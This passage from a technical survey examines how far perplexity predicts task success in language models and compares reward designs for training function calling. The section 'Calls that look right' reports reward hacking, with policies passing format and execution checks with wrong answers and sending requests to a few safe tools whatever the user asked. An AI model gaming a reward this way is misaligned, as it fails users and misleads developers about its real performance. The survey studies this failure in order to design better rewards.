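The theorem assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. Its positional encoding, the numbers that mark where each token stands, must stay within a fixed bounded region however long the input gets. Veličković and colleagues say this holds for most common encodings, including rotary. Decoding is greedy, and no computed probability falls below some tiny positive floor. The theorem also assumes there is an infinite string α whose first *n* bits the model copies correctly for every *n*, giving each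 correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large *N*, there is a string β<sub>N</sub> of *N* bits that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon$$

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is 0, and as the failed copies get longer, their log-perplexity approaches 0, the best possible score.

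The proof uses a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). For such a Transformer and any tolerance, there is a share δ such that two prompts of equal length that end in the same token and differ in at most a share δ of their positions give output probabilities within that tolerance of each other. If we flip one of the first *N* bits of α, with *N* larger than 1/δ, the model's probabilities hardly change, so it still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. This mistake adds a large term to the log-perplexity, but the floor on probabilities limits its size, so dividing by a large enough *N* makes it as small as we like.

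For example, suppose a model copying 10,000 bits gives the correct value of one bit a probability of 0.001 and the correct values of the rest probabilities of almost 1. Its perplexity is 1.0007, but its most likely copy is wrong, and it has only a 0.1% chance of sampling the correct string. The mistake barely changes the perplexity, which averages over all the bits, but it greatly lowers the chance of a correct string, which is the product of their probabilities.

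Veličković and colleagues show that the gradient of the averaged loss on the failed string also shrinks to zero. Supervised fine-tuning on such strings would therefore get almost no signal from the examples the model gets wrong.

They tested the prediction on a small Transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using a string of zeros as α and the same string ending in a 1 as β. As the strings got longer, the models' probabilities on the two inputs moved closer together. The log-perplexities converged, but the chance of copying β correctly fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early. The argument also holds for sampling instead of greedy decoding, provided the total chance of a random slip over the whole string is small. In that case, a model given β most likely outputs α.

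The theorem shows that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. The necessary length also depends on the model, and a 40-token call may well be far too short. Pasten and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect can appear in fairly short inputs, since changing one symbol in 190 zeros never altered the next token in any model they tried, although zero was a reasonable guess in that test. A sceptic can also question the assumption about position, because models became much more sensitive to small changes when Pasten and colleagues switched to a form of attention that scales with input length.

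### Accuracy and confidence

Averaging isn't needed for perplexity to misrank two models. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that gives one answer to each yes-or-no question and always has the same confidence *c* in the answer it picks. If its accuracy is *a*, then its log-perplexity in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

$$L(a,c) = -a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

The model assigns the correct answer probability *c* when it is right and the remaining 1 − *c* when it is wrong. The table shows this calculation for two pairs of models.

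| Pair | Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.435 |

In both pairs the more accurate model has the worse score. In the first pair it is far too confident, and each mistake adds 6.9 nats to its total loss. It would need an accuracy of 92.8% at that confidence to match the other model's score. In the second pair the more accurate model is underconfident, so its many correct answers improve its score only a little.

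For a given accuracy *a*, *L* is lowest when the confidence *c* equals *a*, which means the model is calibrated. At a confidence of 0.88, the overconfident model in the first pair would have a log-perplexity of 0.367, well below the other model's. Among calibrated models with an accuracy above one half, the more accurate one always has the lower log-perplexity, so in this simple setting every disagreement between accuracy and log-perplexity comes from miscalibration. Changing the sampling temperature changes the confidence but not which answer ranks first, so perplexity can rise or fall while every greedy answer stays the same.

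To test this in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar length, log-perplexity and accuracy (measured as micro-F<sub>1</sub>) had a correlation of −0.94 across checkpoints, so perplexity was a good guide to accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident.

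The change in correlation fits the formula. Confidence that was justified on short strings raised perplexity once the model made more mistakes. But the experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and Transformers are known to have trouble extending parity to longer strings. It shows that the ranking can reverse when test inputs differ from the training data. Studies across many trained models are a better guide to how often this happens.

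### Whether the averaging is to blame

Computing perplexity on the date alone fixes the 40-token example. Model A then scores 20 and model B 1.11, which ranks them in the same order as their greedy results. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already argued that perplexity has the same problem with long texts, where the log-likelihood is sound but the average includes too many tokens that don't matter.

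Developers have used low perplexity on long documents as evidence that a model can understand them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared LLaMA2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens, with models built for much longer inputs, and found similar perplexities. Most words are predictable from the text just before them, so a model can have low perplexity without using anything further back.

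Fang and colleagues first separated the two kinds of token in a retrieval task. The model has to find a number in a long list and answer in a full sentence, most of which simply repeats the question. As they varied the length of the list, perplexity on the number itself tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence hardly tracked it at all. Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues had another model find them. For each token *x<sub>i</sub>* it computes

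$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

In the main test, *K* was 4,096. A token counted if the full context made it at least 7.4 times as likely (an LSD above 2) and gave it a probability of at least 0.135, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in a set of government reports had an LSD above 2. Perplexity on the selected tokens, which Fang and colleagues call LongPPL, had correlations of −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84 with three long-context benchmarks across nine models. Ordinary perplexity had correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33 with the same benchmarks.

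In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of similar size on the same data, with small differences in architecture, and extended them all to longer inputs in the same way. The models' scores on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at 32,000 tokens. Loss at the end of pre-training accounted for 29% of the variation in those scores, and loss at the end of the extension accounted for only 6%. LongPPL accounts for about 65%, based on the values the paper lists for each model.

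Plain perplexity tracks task performance better in some comparisons. In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) started every model from the same checkpoint, used the same extra training data and varied only the method of extending the context. Perplexity correlated strongly with task scores among fine-tuned models that compute attention exactly, though some approximate methods did not fit the pattern. This result may differ from Bertsch and colleagues' because Lu and colleagues compared descendants of a single model, while Bertsch and colleagues compared architectures.

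Fang and colleagues needed a capable outside model to select tokens, because LongPPL stopped distinguishing good models from bad ones when each model selected its own. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that estimates often became unstable on texts with fewer than ten selected tokens, and a function call may have only two or three tokens that matter. The selection rule is also specific to long inputs. In a comparison of reasoning strategies on short texts, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for LongPPL.

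The decisive tokens also don't always account for the whole difference in perplexity. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differ only in a few words, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". In their main language tasks, those words never accounted for all of the difference, and some of it came from the full stop at the end. The probability a model assigns to a later token can depend on an earlier one, so a rule that keeps only the obvious tokens may discard useful evidence.

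Fang and colleagues are probably right about most of the long-context failures, and the copying theorem supports them because it relies on averaging one mistake over many tokens. But the accuracy formula has only one answer token, so there is nothing to average, and the more accurate model still has the worse perplexity in both pairs. Better token selection would correct the ranking of models A and B, but not the penalty for overconfidence. Veličković and colleagues also attribute the problem to both the averaging and the log-likelihood.

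### What a success rate leaves out

Perplexity also reflects changes that a success rate misses. If further training raises model A's probability for the correct date from 0.05 to 0.45, perplexity falls from 1.09 to 1.03, but greedy decoding still outputs "13" and the success rate stays at zero. This sensitivity is one reason some researchers have tried likelihood itself as a reward.

The most important of these is calibration. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask on a Wednesday to move a meeting to "Monday" mean the coming Monday and 30% mean the one after. A model that gives the two dates probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible log-perplexity here, 0.611. With plain sampling, it picks the right date 58% of the time. A model that gives 0.99 to the coming Monday is right almost 70% of the time, but its log-perplexity is 1.389. A developer who looks only at success would choose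 the second model, and training with a reward of 1 for the right date and 0 for the wrong one would also favor it. But only the first model's probabilities show that the request is ambiguous, and software could use them to decide when to ask the user which Monday they mean.

However, perplexity doesn't measure calibration alone. In the yes-or-no setting, a log-perplexity of 0.500 could come from a calibrated model with 80% accuracy or from a model with 92.8% accuracy that is 99.9% confident in every answer. A developer also needs to know their accuracy to tell them apart.

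## Correlation studies: does perplexity track success after post-training?

The copying proof and the accuracy formula establish that perplexity can rank two models wrongly, but not how often it does so among the models people train. To find out, researchers measure perplexity and task success on a collection of models and correlate the two. Because lower perplexity is better, a correlation near −1 would make perplexity a good stand-in for success, while one near 0 would make it useless as a linear predictor.

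Doubts about perplexity began in speech recognition. In the 1990s, speech recognisers used a language model to help choose between word sequences that sounded alike, and a better language model was expected to reduce word errors. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (Dudy and Bedrick, 2020) cites papers from 1997 and 1999 that observed that perplexity often failed to correlate with performance in the application. The 1999 paper, by Ito and colleagues, also warned against relying only on the word error rate, which is specific to speech recognition. Dudy and Bedrick add that models now split text into tokens in different ways, so their perplexities per token cannot be compared. For example, "velociraptor" may take one model a single prediction and another several.

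Two teams developing instruction-following models found that loss and perplexity on held-out examples were poor guides to how long to train. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models behind OpenAI's InstructGPT overfitted after one epoch (one pass over the training examples), as measured by held-out loss, but that more epochs improved both the reward model's score and people's ratings. OpenAI used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT model. In *LIMA* (2023), perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rose during training, while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers on a six-point scale improved. The team chose a checkpoint by hand using 50 examples.

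These are side observations from single projects, and they concern how good the answers seemed to a reader rather than whether the model accomplished a task. They fit the accuracy formula's penalty for overconfidence, since a model that sees the same examples repeatedly tends to become more confident.

### EvoLM

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, tested the relationship much more directly. They trained more than 100 models with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch, so they controlled everything the models had seen. They trained the models first on educational web pages, then on mathematical text, and then with SFT on mathematics questions with worked answers. Many of the models also went through reinforcement learning with PPO, where the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems similar to the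 training questions and four sets covering code, logic, tables and common sense.

For each post-trained model, Qi and colleagues computed perplexity on a validation set and compared it with accuracy on the tests. The correlations were close to zero. They then used an existing 8-billion-parameter outcome reward model, which scores complete responses, and averaged its scores over 16 responses per question. On most tasks, this average had a correlation of roughly 0.62 to 0.84 with accuracy, measured by whether the most common answer among the 16 was right. The correlation was low on StrategyQA, the common-sense set. Qi and colleagues suggest that those questions depend more on knowledge than on explicit deduction, or that the reward model was a poor fit for them.

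All the models in the reward-model comparison came from the same 1-billion-parameter base model, so their accuracies fell in a fairly narrow range, which makes any correlation harder to find. But the reward model's scores correlated with accuracy in that range, so noise in the accuracy figures can't fully explain why perplexity did not.

Two features of the design may have made perplexity look worse than it is. Qi and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. They varied SFT from 1 to 32 epochs, and if perplexity fell and then rose while accuracy kept improving, the coefficient could be near zero even though the two followed a regular curve. The post-trained models also include both SFT models and models that went on to reinforcement learning, which raises accuracy without training the model to predict the validation text. Combining the two groups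 would obscure any relationship that held among the SFT models alone. A developer comparing one-epoch SFT models might therefore find perplexity more useful than the overall result suggests. Qi and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to miscalibration, but the missing correlation is also their evidence for miscalibration.

The better predictor in this study was a learned score rather than a verifiable reward. It has the weaknesses of any reward model, and nobody had trained these models to raise it. It may predict better than perplexity because it is computed from the models' own responses, while validation perplexity is computed from text somebody else wrote. Qi and colleagues recommend it when there are few test questions or when a program can't easily extract and check the answer. If a developer has a reliable checker, counting correct answers is simpler and measures success directly.

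Measured success also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled responses is correct. In one comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the mathematics tests from 12.8% to 17.5% under greedy decoding and pass@16 from 34.5% to 45.1%. In a separate experiment that ran for up to 32 epochs, single-answer accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs, but pass@16 fell sharply after 4. Among problems with at least one correct response, the share of correct responses kept rising. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but no longer solved some others at all. The longer training therefore helped a user who gets one answer but hurt a system that samples 16 answers and has a checker choose. Researchers disagree about how general this pattern is.

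The models in the suite are less varied than one might expect from their number, because they share an architecture and sources of training data, and a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math-Instruct, generated the responses for SFT. They are also weak. A 4-billion-parameter model that went through every stage of training solved 27.8% of the mathematics problems under greedy decoding. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

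### Predicting the result of later reinforcement learning

Many developers run SFT first and reinforcement learning afterwards, sometimes with a separate team for each stage. The SFT team usually hands over the model with the best success rate, assuming it will also be the best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this assumption in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), using more than a million GPU hours. They made SFT versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct with different numbers of examples and epochs. They then trained each version with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

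The table gives the rank correlation between the accuracy predicted from each measure after SFT and the actual accuracy after reinforcement learning. Held-out loss is the logarithm of perplexity on SFT examples the model had not trained on.

| Measure after SFT | Llama (16 models) | Mistral (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one answer (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
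| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Here held-out loss, a procedural statistic, predicted the final result better than the success rate after SFT did. This is probably because repeated training on the same examples keeps raising the success rate after SFT but leaves less for reinforcement learning to improve. With Mistral, SFT performance improved for up to four epochs, but the result after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Held-out loss rises when this overtraining begins, so it can reveal a problem that the success rate doesn't show. Qi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produced smaller gains in overtrained SFT models, using a different algorithm and much smaller models.

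This also changes how to read the InstructGPT and LIMA observations, since training past the lowest held-out loss can be the right choice if SFT is the last stage but the wrong one if reinforcement learning follows. The near-zero correlations in *EvoLM* don't contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because *EvoLM* compared perplexity with the same model's accuracy, while Kang and colleagues used loss to predict accuracy after another stage of training.

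Pass@64, which did about as well as loss, is an outcome measure. To estimate it, Kang and colleagues drew *n* responses to a problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the chance that *k* responses picked at random from the *n* include a correct one. They then averaged this over problems. Suppose a model gets 4 of 256 responses right on some problem. Its pass@1 there is 1.6%, so the problem barely affects the ordinary success rate, but its pass@64 is about 69%. In GRPO with 16 rollouts, as in these runs, about 22% of the groups for that problem would contain a correct response to reinforce. Pass@64 therefore gives a lot of weight to problems that the model can't yet solve reliably but could learn from.

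Kang and colleagues also consider loss unusable for comparing models trained on different SFT datasets. If one model trained on short solutions and another on long ones, each will have lower loss on text like its own training data, whichever is the better starting point. Pass@64 still predicted final results well, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. Training on the shortest solutions gave quick gains in SFT but often led to a worse final result than training on solutions of mixed length.

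Loss predicted final accuracy better than pass@64 did on the Mistral models. It explained 79% of the variation in accuracy among models left out of the fit, against 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1. All three figures varied a great deal with the choice of models for the fit. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.78 has an approximate 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.90 has one of about 0.6 to 0.98. The order of the three measures is more believable because pass@1 also came last on the Llama models.

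Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlation tables and presented it as an example, because there was so little difference to predict. SFT raised its success rate substantially, but most of the resulting models finished reinforcement learning at about the same level, and some ended up worse than if they had skipped SFT. The high correlations therefore come from the two models for which the choice of SFT mattered.

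The results also don't show that a lower loss causes reinforcement learning to go better, since the number of epochs affects both. A developer could lower an overconfident model's held-out loss by recalibrating its probabilities, but these experiments don't test whether that would improve the final result.

### Base models and edited models

Perplexity has a better record before post-training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a "perplexity-capability correspondence", which says that models pre-trained on the same data with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. The paper uses this to study design choices from the loss alone, on models with as few as 4 million parameters, far too small for most tasks. It reports the loss in bits per character, which avoids Dudy and Bedrick's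 objection about tokens.

Lourie and colleagues credit the finding to a 2025 paper by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and build on it as an assumption. They explain that the assumption is attractive because predicting task performance directly from a model's size and data often fails. In earlier work, they found that as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Loss improves more smoothly, so researchers predict the loss first and then use it to predict capability.

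The correspondence has exceptions. The long-context models of Bertsch and colleagues also shared their training data, but their pre-training loss predicted their benchmark scores poorly. Post-training also usually removes the condition that the correspondence depends on. Developers change the examples, and reinforcement learning changes the objective too, so two models with equal perplexity may have reached it in very different ways. We would therefore expect held-out loss to fail as a predictor across SFT datasets, as it did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

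Perplexity can also detect serious damage to a finished model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, studied methods that update a single fact by directly changing some of a model's weights. One edit, meant to update GPT-J with the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, left the model unable to write coherent text. Testing a model on many tasks after every edit would take too long, so they examined whether perplexity could serve as a faster check. They edited three models to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity, from the original level up to about 50,000, and tested them on tasks such as common-sense reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. Higher perplexity went with worse performance on every task.

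For example, one edited version of GPT-2-XL had a perplexity of 68 and scored 71% on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations. Another had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 55%, close to guessing. A difference that large is easy to interpret, but two candidate checkpoints from the same SFT run may differ in perplexity by only a few per cent. Yang and colleagues say they intend the measure for drastic changes, not for precise comparisons between models.

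### Compressed financial models

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with both large and small differences. The study compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways and tested the results on financial tasks. Compression is "post-training" in another sense, since it reduces the resources needed to run a trained model and involves neither SFT nor reinforcement learning. Four of the methods use quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, and two use pruning, which removes some of its weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, and the average drop in performance on each type of task, in percentage points. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.22.

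| Method | Type | Perplexity | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions it misplaces GPTQ, which has a lower perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all four question sets, by nearly nine points on one of them. The rank correlation between perplexity and the loss on numerical questions is still 0.83 across the six methods, though it drops to 0.4 among the four quantization methods. Perplexity easily separates pruning from quantization, as it separated the collapsed edited models from the healthy ones, but it would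 be little help to a developer choosing between two good quantization methods.

The way Ye and colleagues scored the tasks may explain part of the contrast. For classification, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, without generating text. For the numerical questions, the model wrote out its working and an answer, and another language model judged most of the results. Perplexity therefore did best where the task score also came directly from the model's probabilities. Ye and colleagues also measured perplexity only on encyclopedia text, and measuring it on financial questions with worked answers might have ranked GPTQ correctly.

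Some failures appear only when a model generates text. On questions that required a written answer, the uncompressed models typically reached the 2,048-token limit less than 4% of the time, but the most damaged pruned model reached it about 45% of the time, mostly because it repeated itself or became incoherent. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem after reinforcement learning on 350,000 or more examples, when responses often exceeded the models' context window and accuracy dropped. Perplexity on a fixed text can be high in such cases, as it was for Wanda, but it doesn't measure whether the model stops writing.

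Having a second model compute perplexity on the generated text doesn't solve this. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found that repetition can lower this perplexity, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was a better guide to fluency. Their study was about fluency, though, and a fluent response can still contain the wrong answer.

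### Choosing a measure at each stage

During pre-training, loss is a sensible way to compare designs as long as the data stays fixed. Small base models fail most tasks, so success rates would hardly distinguish them.

If a model is going to users after SFT, its success rate on held-out tasks is the relevant measure, and a rise in held-out loss is not enough reason to reject it. If reinforcement learning comes next, Kang and colleagues advise first dropping the candidates that have both a lower success rate and a higher loss than others, then ranking the rest by pass@*k* with a large *k*. Loss takes little compute to measure but is useful only for comparing models trained on the same SFT data. Pass@*k* can also compare models trained on different datasets, but it requires at least *k* responses per problem, which takes a lot of compute when responses are long.

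In these studies, perplexity on reference responses is of little use after reinforcement learning, and developers should instead measure the success rate within the number of attempts that the deployed system will allow. After editing or compression, a jump in perplexity is a good reason to stop and investigate. A small change doesn't show that the model is intact, so Ye and colleagues recommend running the changed model and the original on the same examples and reporting results for each type of task separately.

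The evidence for this advice comes mostly from mathematics problems and short question-answering tasks. Qi and colleagues say they did not study tool calling, and Kang and colleagues leave agents to future work.

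## Training experiments on function calling

The idea of rewarding a model for what its call returns is older than today's chatbots. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, trained a small network to turn questions about Wikipedia tables into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. During training, a program ran each query and set the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the query is invalid} \\ -1 & \text{if it runs and returns the wrong result} \\ +1 & \text{if it runs and returns the right result} \end{cases}$$

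Zhong and colleagues used this reward for the part of a query that filters rows. The conditions `age > 18 AND gender = "male"` return the same rows in either order, but training on reference queries penalises the order that the reference doesn't use. They applied reinforcement learning only to that part, after ordinary training on reference queries. This raised the share of questions with a correct result from 57.1% to 59.4%. Most of the total improvement, from 35.9% to 59.4%, came from limiting the network's output to the column names, the words of the question and SQL's own vocabulary, which added 17.4 points. Building in the structure of a query added another 3.8. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later work found that reinforcement learning helped only a little here, because the model still wrote the conditions in sequence,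 which was unnecessary.

Function calls raise the ordering problem again, and a task may also need several calls that depend on each other. Since 2025, researchers have tried different rewards for function calling.

### The reward designs

The simplest design is all or nothing. Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, describe how the developers of Nemotron-Tool-N1 trained Qwen2.5 models this way in 2025, with a reward that requires both a valid reasoning format and a correct call:

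$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{format valid}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{call correct}]$$

The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions beat several SFT models on BFCL and on a similar test called API-Bank.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit instead:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \left(6 \cdot \frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3\right)$$

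The format term is 0 or 1. For the correctness term in brackets, the checker compares the model's calls with the reference calls. It measures the overlap in function names and in parameter names, and counts the matching argument values. *S*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible total, so correctness runs from −3 to 3.

PROVE, the training system of Abdelaziz and colleagues, runs every call. It has 20 simulated services with 343 tools between them, covering banking, calendars, shopping and so on, and its reward has five parts:

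$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{arg}}$$

Validity measures whether a call has a valid function name and parameters and runs without errors. Coverage is the share of reference steps that the model made in a workable order. A step counts if the function and parameter names match, even if the values differ. Efficiency penalizes surplus calls. The last two terms are the share of the model's calls that use a function from the reference and the share of argument values that match.

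TIER, the reward of Kulkarni and colleagues, needs no reference sequence, though it does need an expected answer:

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{schema}} + R_{\text{exec}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{10}$$

The four parts are worth up to 1, 3, 1 and 5 points, so a correct answer accounts for half of the reward.

Laskar and colleagues used their own graded reward, which gives 0.2 for a readable call, up to 0.3 for the right function names and up to 0.5 for the right arguments, and subtracts 0.1 for each extra call.

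The table shows the scores under each design for three ways of moving the call with Ana: the correct `update_event` for Monday, the same update with Tuesday's date, and an unnecessary lookup of the event followed by the correct update. All three run without error. For TIER, we assume the answer check is based on the calendar.

| Reward | Correct call | Tuesday's date | Lookup, then correct call |
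|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 4 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Laskar and colleagues | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| PROVE | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| TIER | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under PROVE's reward, the call for the wrong day scores higher than the correct call with a lookup. The wrong date removes only half of the 0.1 for argument values, while the lookup removes half of the 0.2 for function names. The order is the same for a four-call task with two arguments per call, as long as the reference doesn't include the lookup.

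All these experiments used GRPO. Suppose a group of four contains the three outputs above and one unreadable output that scores 0. PROVE's reward gives advantages of +0.67 to the correct call, +0.58 to the Tuesday call, +0.48 to the lookup version and −1.73 to the unreadable output, so training would make the Tuesday call more likely. TIER's reward gives the Tuesday call an advantage of −0.30, because the missing answer puts it below the group's average. The problem is worst early in training, when unreadable calls are common and keep the average low.

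### Binary and graded signals

A binary reward gives the Tuesday call the same score as gibberish. This matters little if other rollouts in the group succeed, but on longer tasks they rarely do. Suppose a policy gets each argument right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete a call with two arguments 49% of the time, but a task with twelve only 1.4% of the time. On the twelve-argument task, about 89% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success and so provide no training signal. A graded reward can still score a rollout with eleven correct arguments above one with six.

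Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on DepthBench, a set of 1,710 requests that they wrote for 163 working tools and sorted by how many dependent calls each request needs. The test requests use different tools from the training requests. The team trained Qwen3-8B separately with each of three rewards and kept everything else the same. The table shows the percentage of test requests the model got right.

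| Training reward | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format and final answer only | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 90.0 | 14.7 | 24.4 | 0 |
| TIER | 99.4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 90.0 |

The outcome reward worked very well where the untrained model already succeeded about half the time, and hardly at all where it never succeeded. This would be expected if nearly every group for a multi-step request was all zeros. A binary reward may still be able to teach multi-step tasks. With three worked examples in the prompt, the same untrained model got 72% of the two-call requests and 50% of the six-call requests right, so a developer who began with such examples, or with a short round of SFT, would have had plenty of successes to reinforce. The main comparison doesn't include such a run.

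The gap also nearly closes on external benchmarks. On BFCL, the TIER-trained model scored 68.9%, the one trained on format and answer 66.3%, and the untrained model 64.3%. A model trained with the ToolRL reward scored only 37.3%, far below the untrained model, but developers of a competing method did that retraining on their own data.

In ToolRL's experiments, partial credit beat a stricter reward that required the whole set of calls to match. BFCL scores were 46.2% with partial credit against 36.7% with the stricter reward for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 44.1% against 36.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-3B (53.0% against 51.4%). Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to the stricter reward's sparser signal, but this explanation fits the 1.5B model's results poorly. On one large group of tests that compares calls with references, the two versions scored almost the same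 (78.0% and 76.4%). The biggest loss was in recognising that no available tool fits a request, where the score fell from 56.4% to 12.2%, and that skill has no obvious connection with a coarser check on arguments.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, also argue for graded rewards, but the gain they report depends heavily on how it is tested. Their training environment replays more than 100,000 stored responses from Booking.com. Half of the reward is for the validity of individual calls, and half is for making the right calls in the right order. When they trained and tested Qwen3-8B on the same 100 requests, the share of turns it completed rose from 37.5% to 52.1%. When they trained it on separate synthetic requests and used the full test set, the share rose from 34.4% to 36.4%, but it fell to 30.2% with a larger synthetic set. The gain on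 the same 100 requests shows that the model can learn from the reward, but the results with separate training requests are a better estimate of what a developer would gain.

### Calls that look right

A policy can earn partial credit without doing the task. Kulkarni and colleagues based half of the total reward on whether the answer was correct, because at lower weights their models passed the other checks with wrong answers. Training then stalled before answer correctness had much influence.

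One of their ablations, which removed the schema check but kept the rewards for format, execution and the answer, showed the same behaviour in more detail. Adding the execution reward lowered accuracy on one-call requests, the easiest task, from 94.4% to 87.3%. The training logs showed that the policy sent most requests to a few safe tools that always ran, whatever the user had asked for. Adding the schema check without the execution reward brought a small improvement, and only the full combination worked on long sequences.

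Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure when they rewarded only the order of calls. About 90% of the resulting calls ran, but only about 52% matched the reference. When they rewarded only the individual calls, the model produced good calls but lost the ability to put them together. They ran these ablations in the setting where training and test requests were the same, so the figures show what the model learns from each reward but give little evidence of how it would handle new requests.

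A reward can also guard against wrong values without weighting the final answer. The reward of Laskar and colleagues has no answer term, but the Tuesday call still loses a quarter of the total under it. The penalty for a wrong value must be larger than the penalty for any harmless action the policy might take instead. PROVE's reward doesn't meet this condition in the Ana example, although its weights worked reasonably well on the benchmarks. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that much higher weights for argument values did not bring similar gains.

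### Surplus calls and abstention

Coverage rewards encourage a policy to make too many calls, because each extra call is another chance to match a step in the reference. PROVE counters this with a budget. If the reference has *n* calls, the budget is

$$B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil, \qquad R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

A four-call task has a budget of six calls, so this term does not penalize two extra lookups. Twelve calls would give an efficiency score of −0.5, which adds −0.075 to the total reward after weighting by 0.15.

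To see which terms mattered, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward changed. They name the allowance for extra calls and the function-name term as the two most important parts, each worth about nine points. These figures are sums over three benchmarks:

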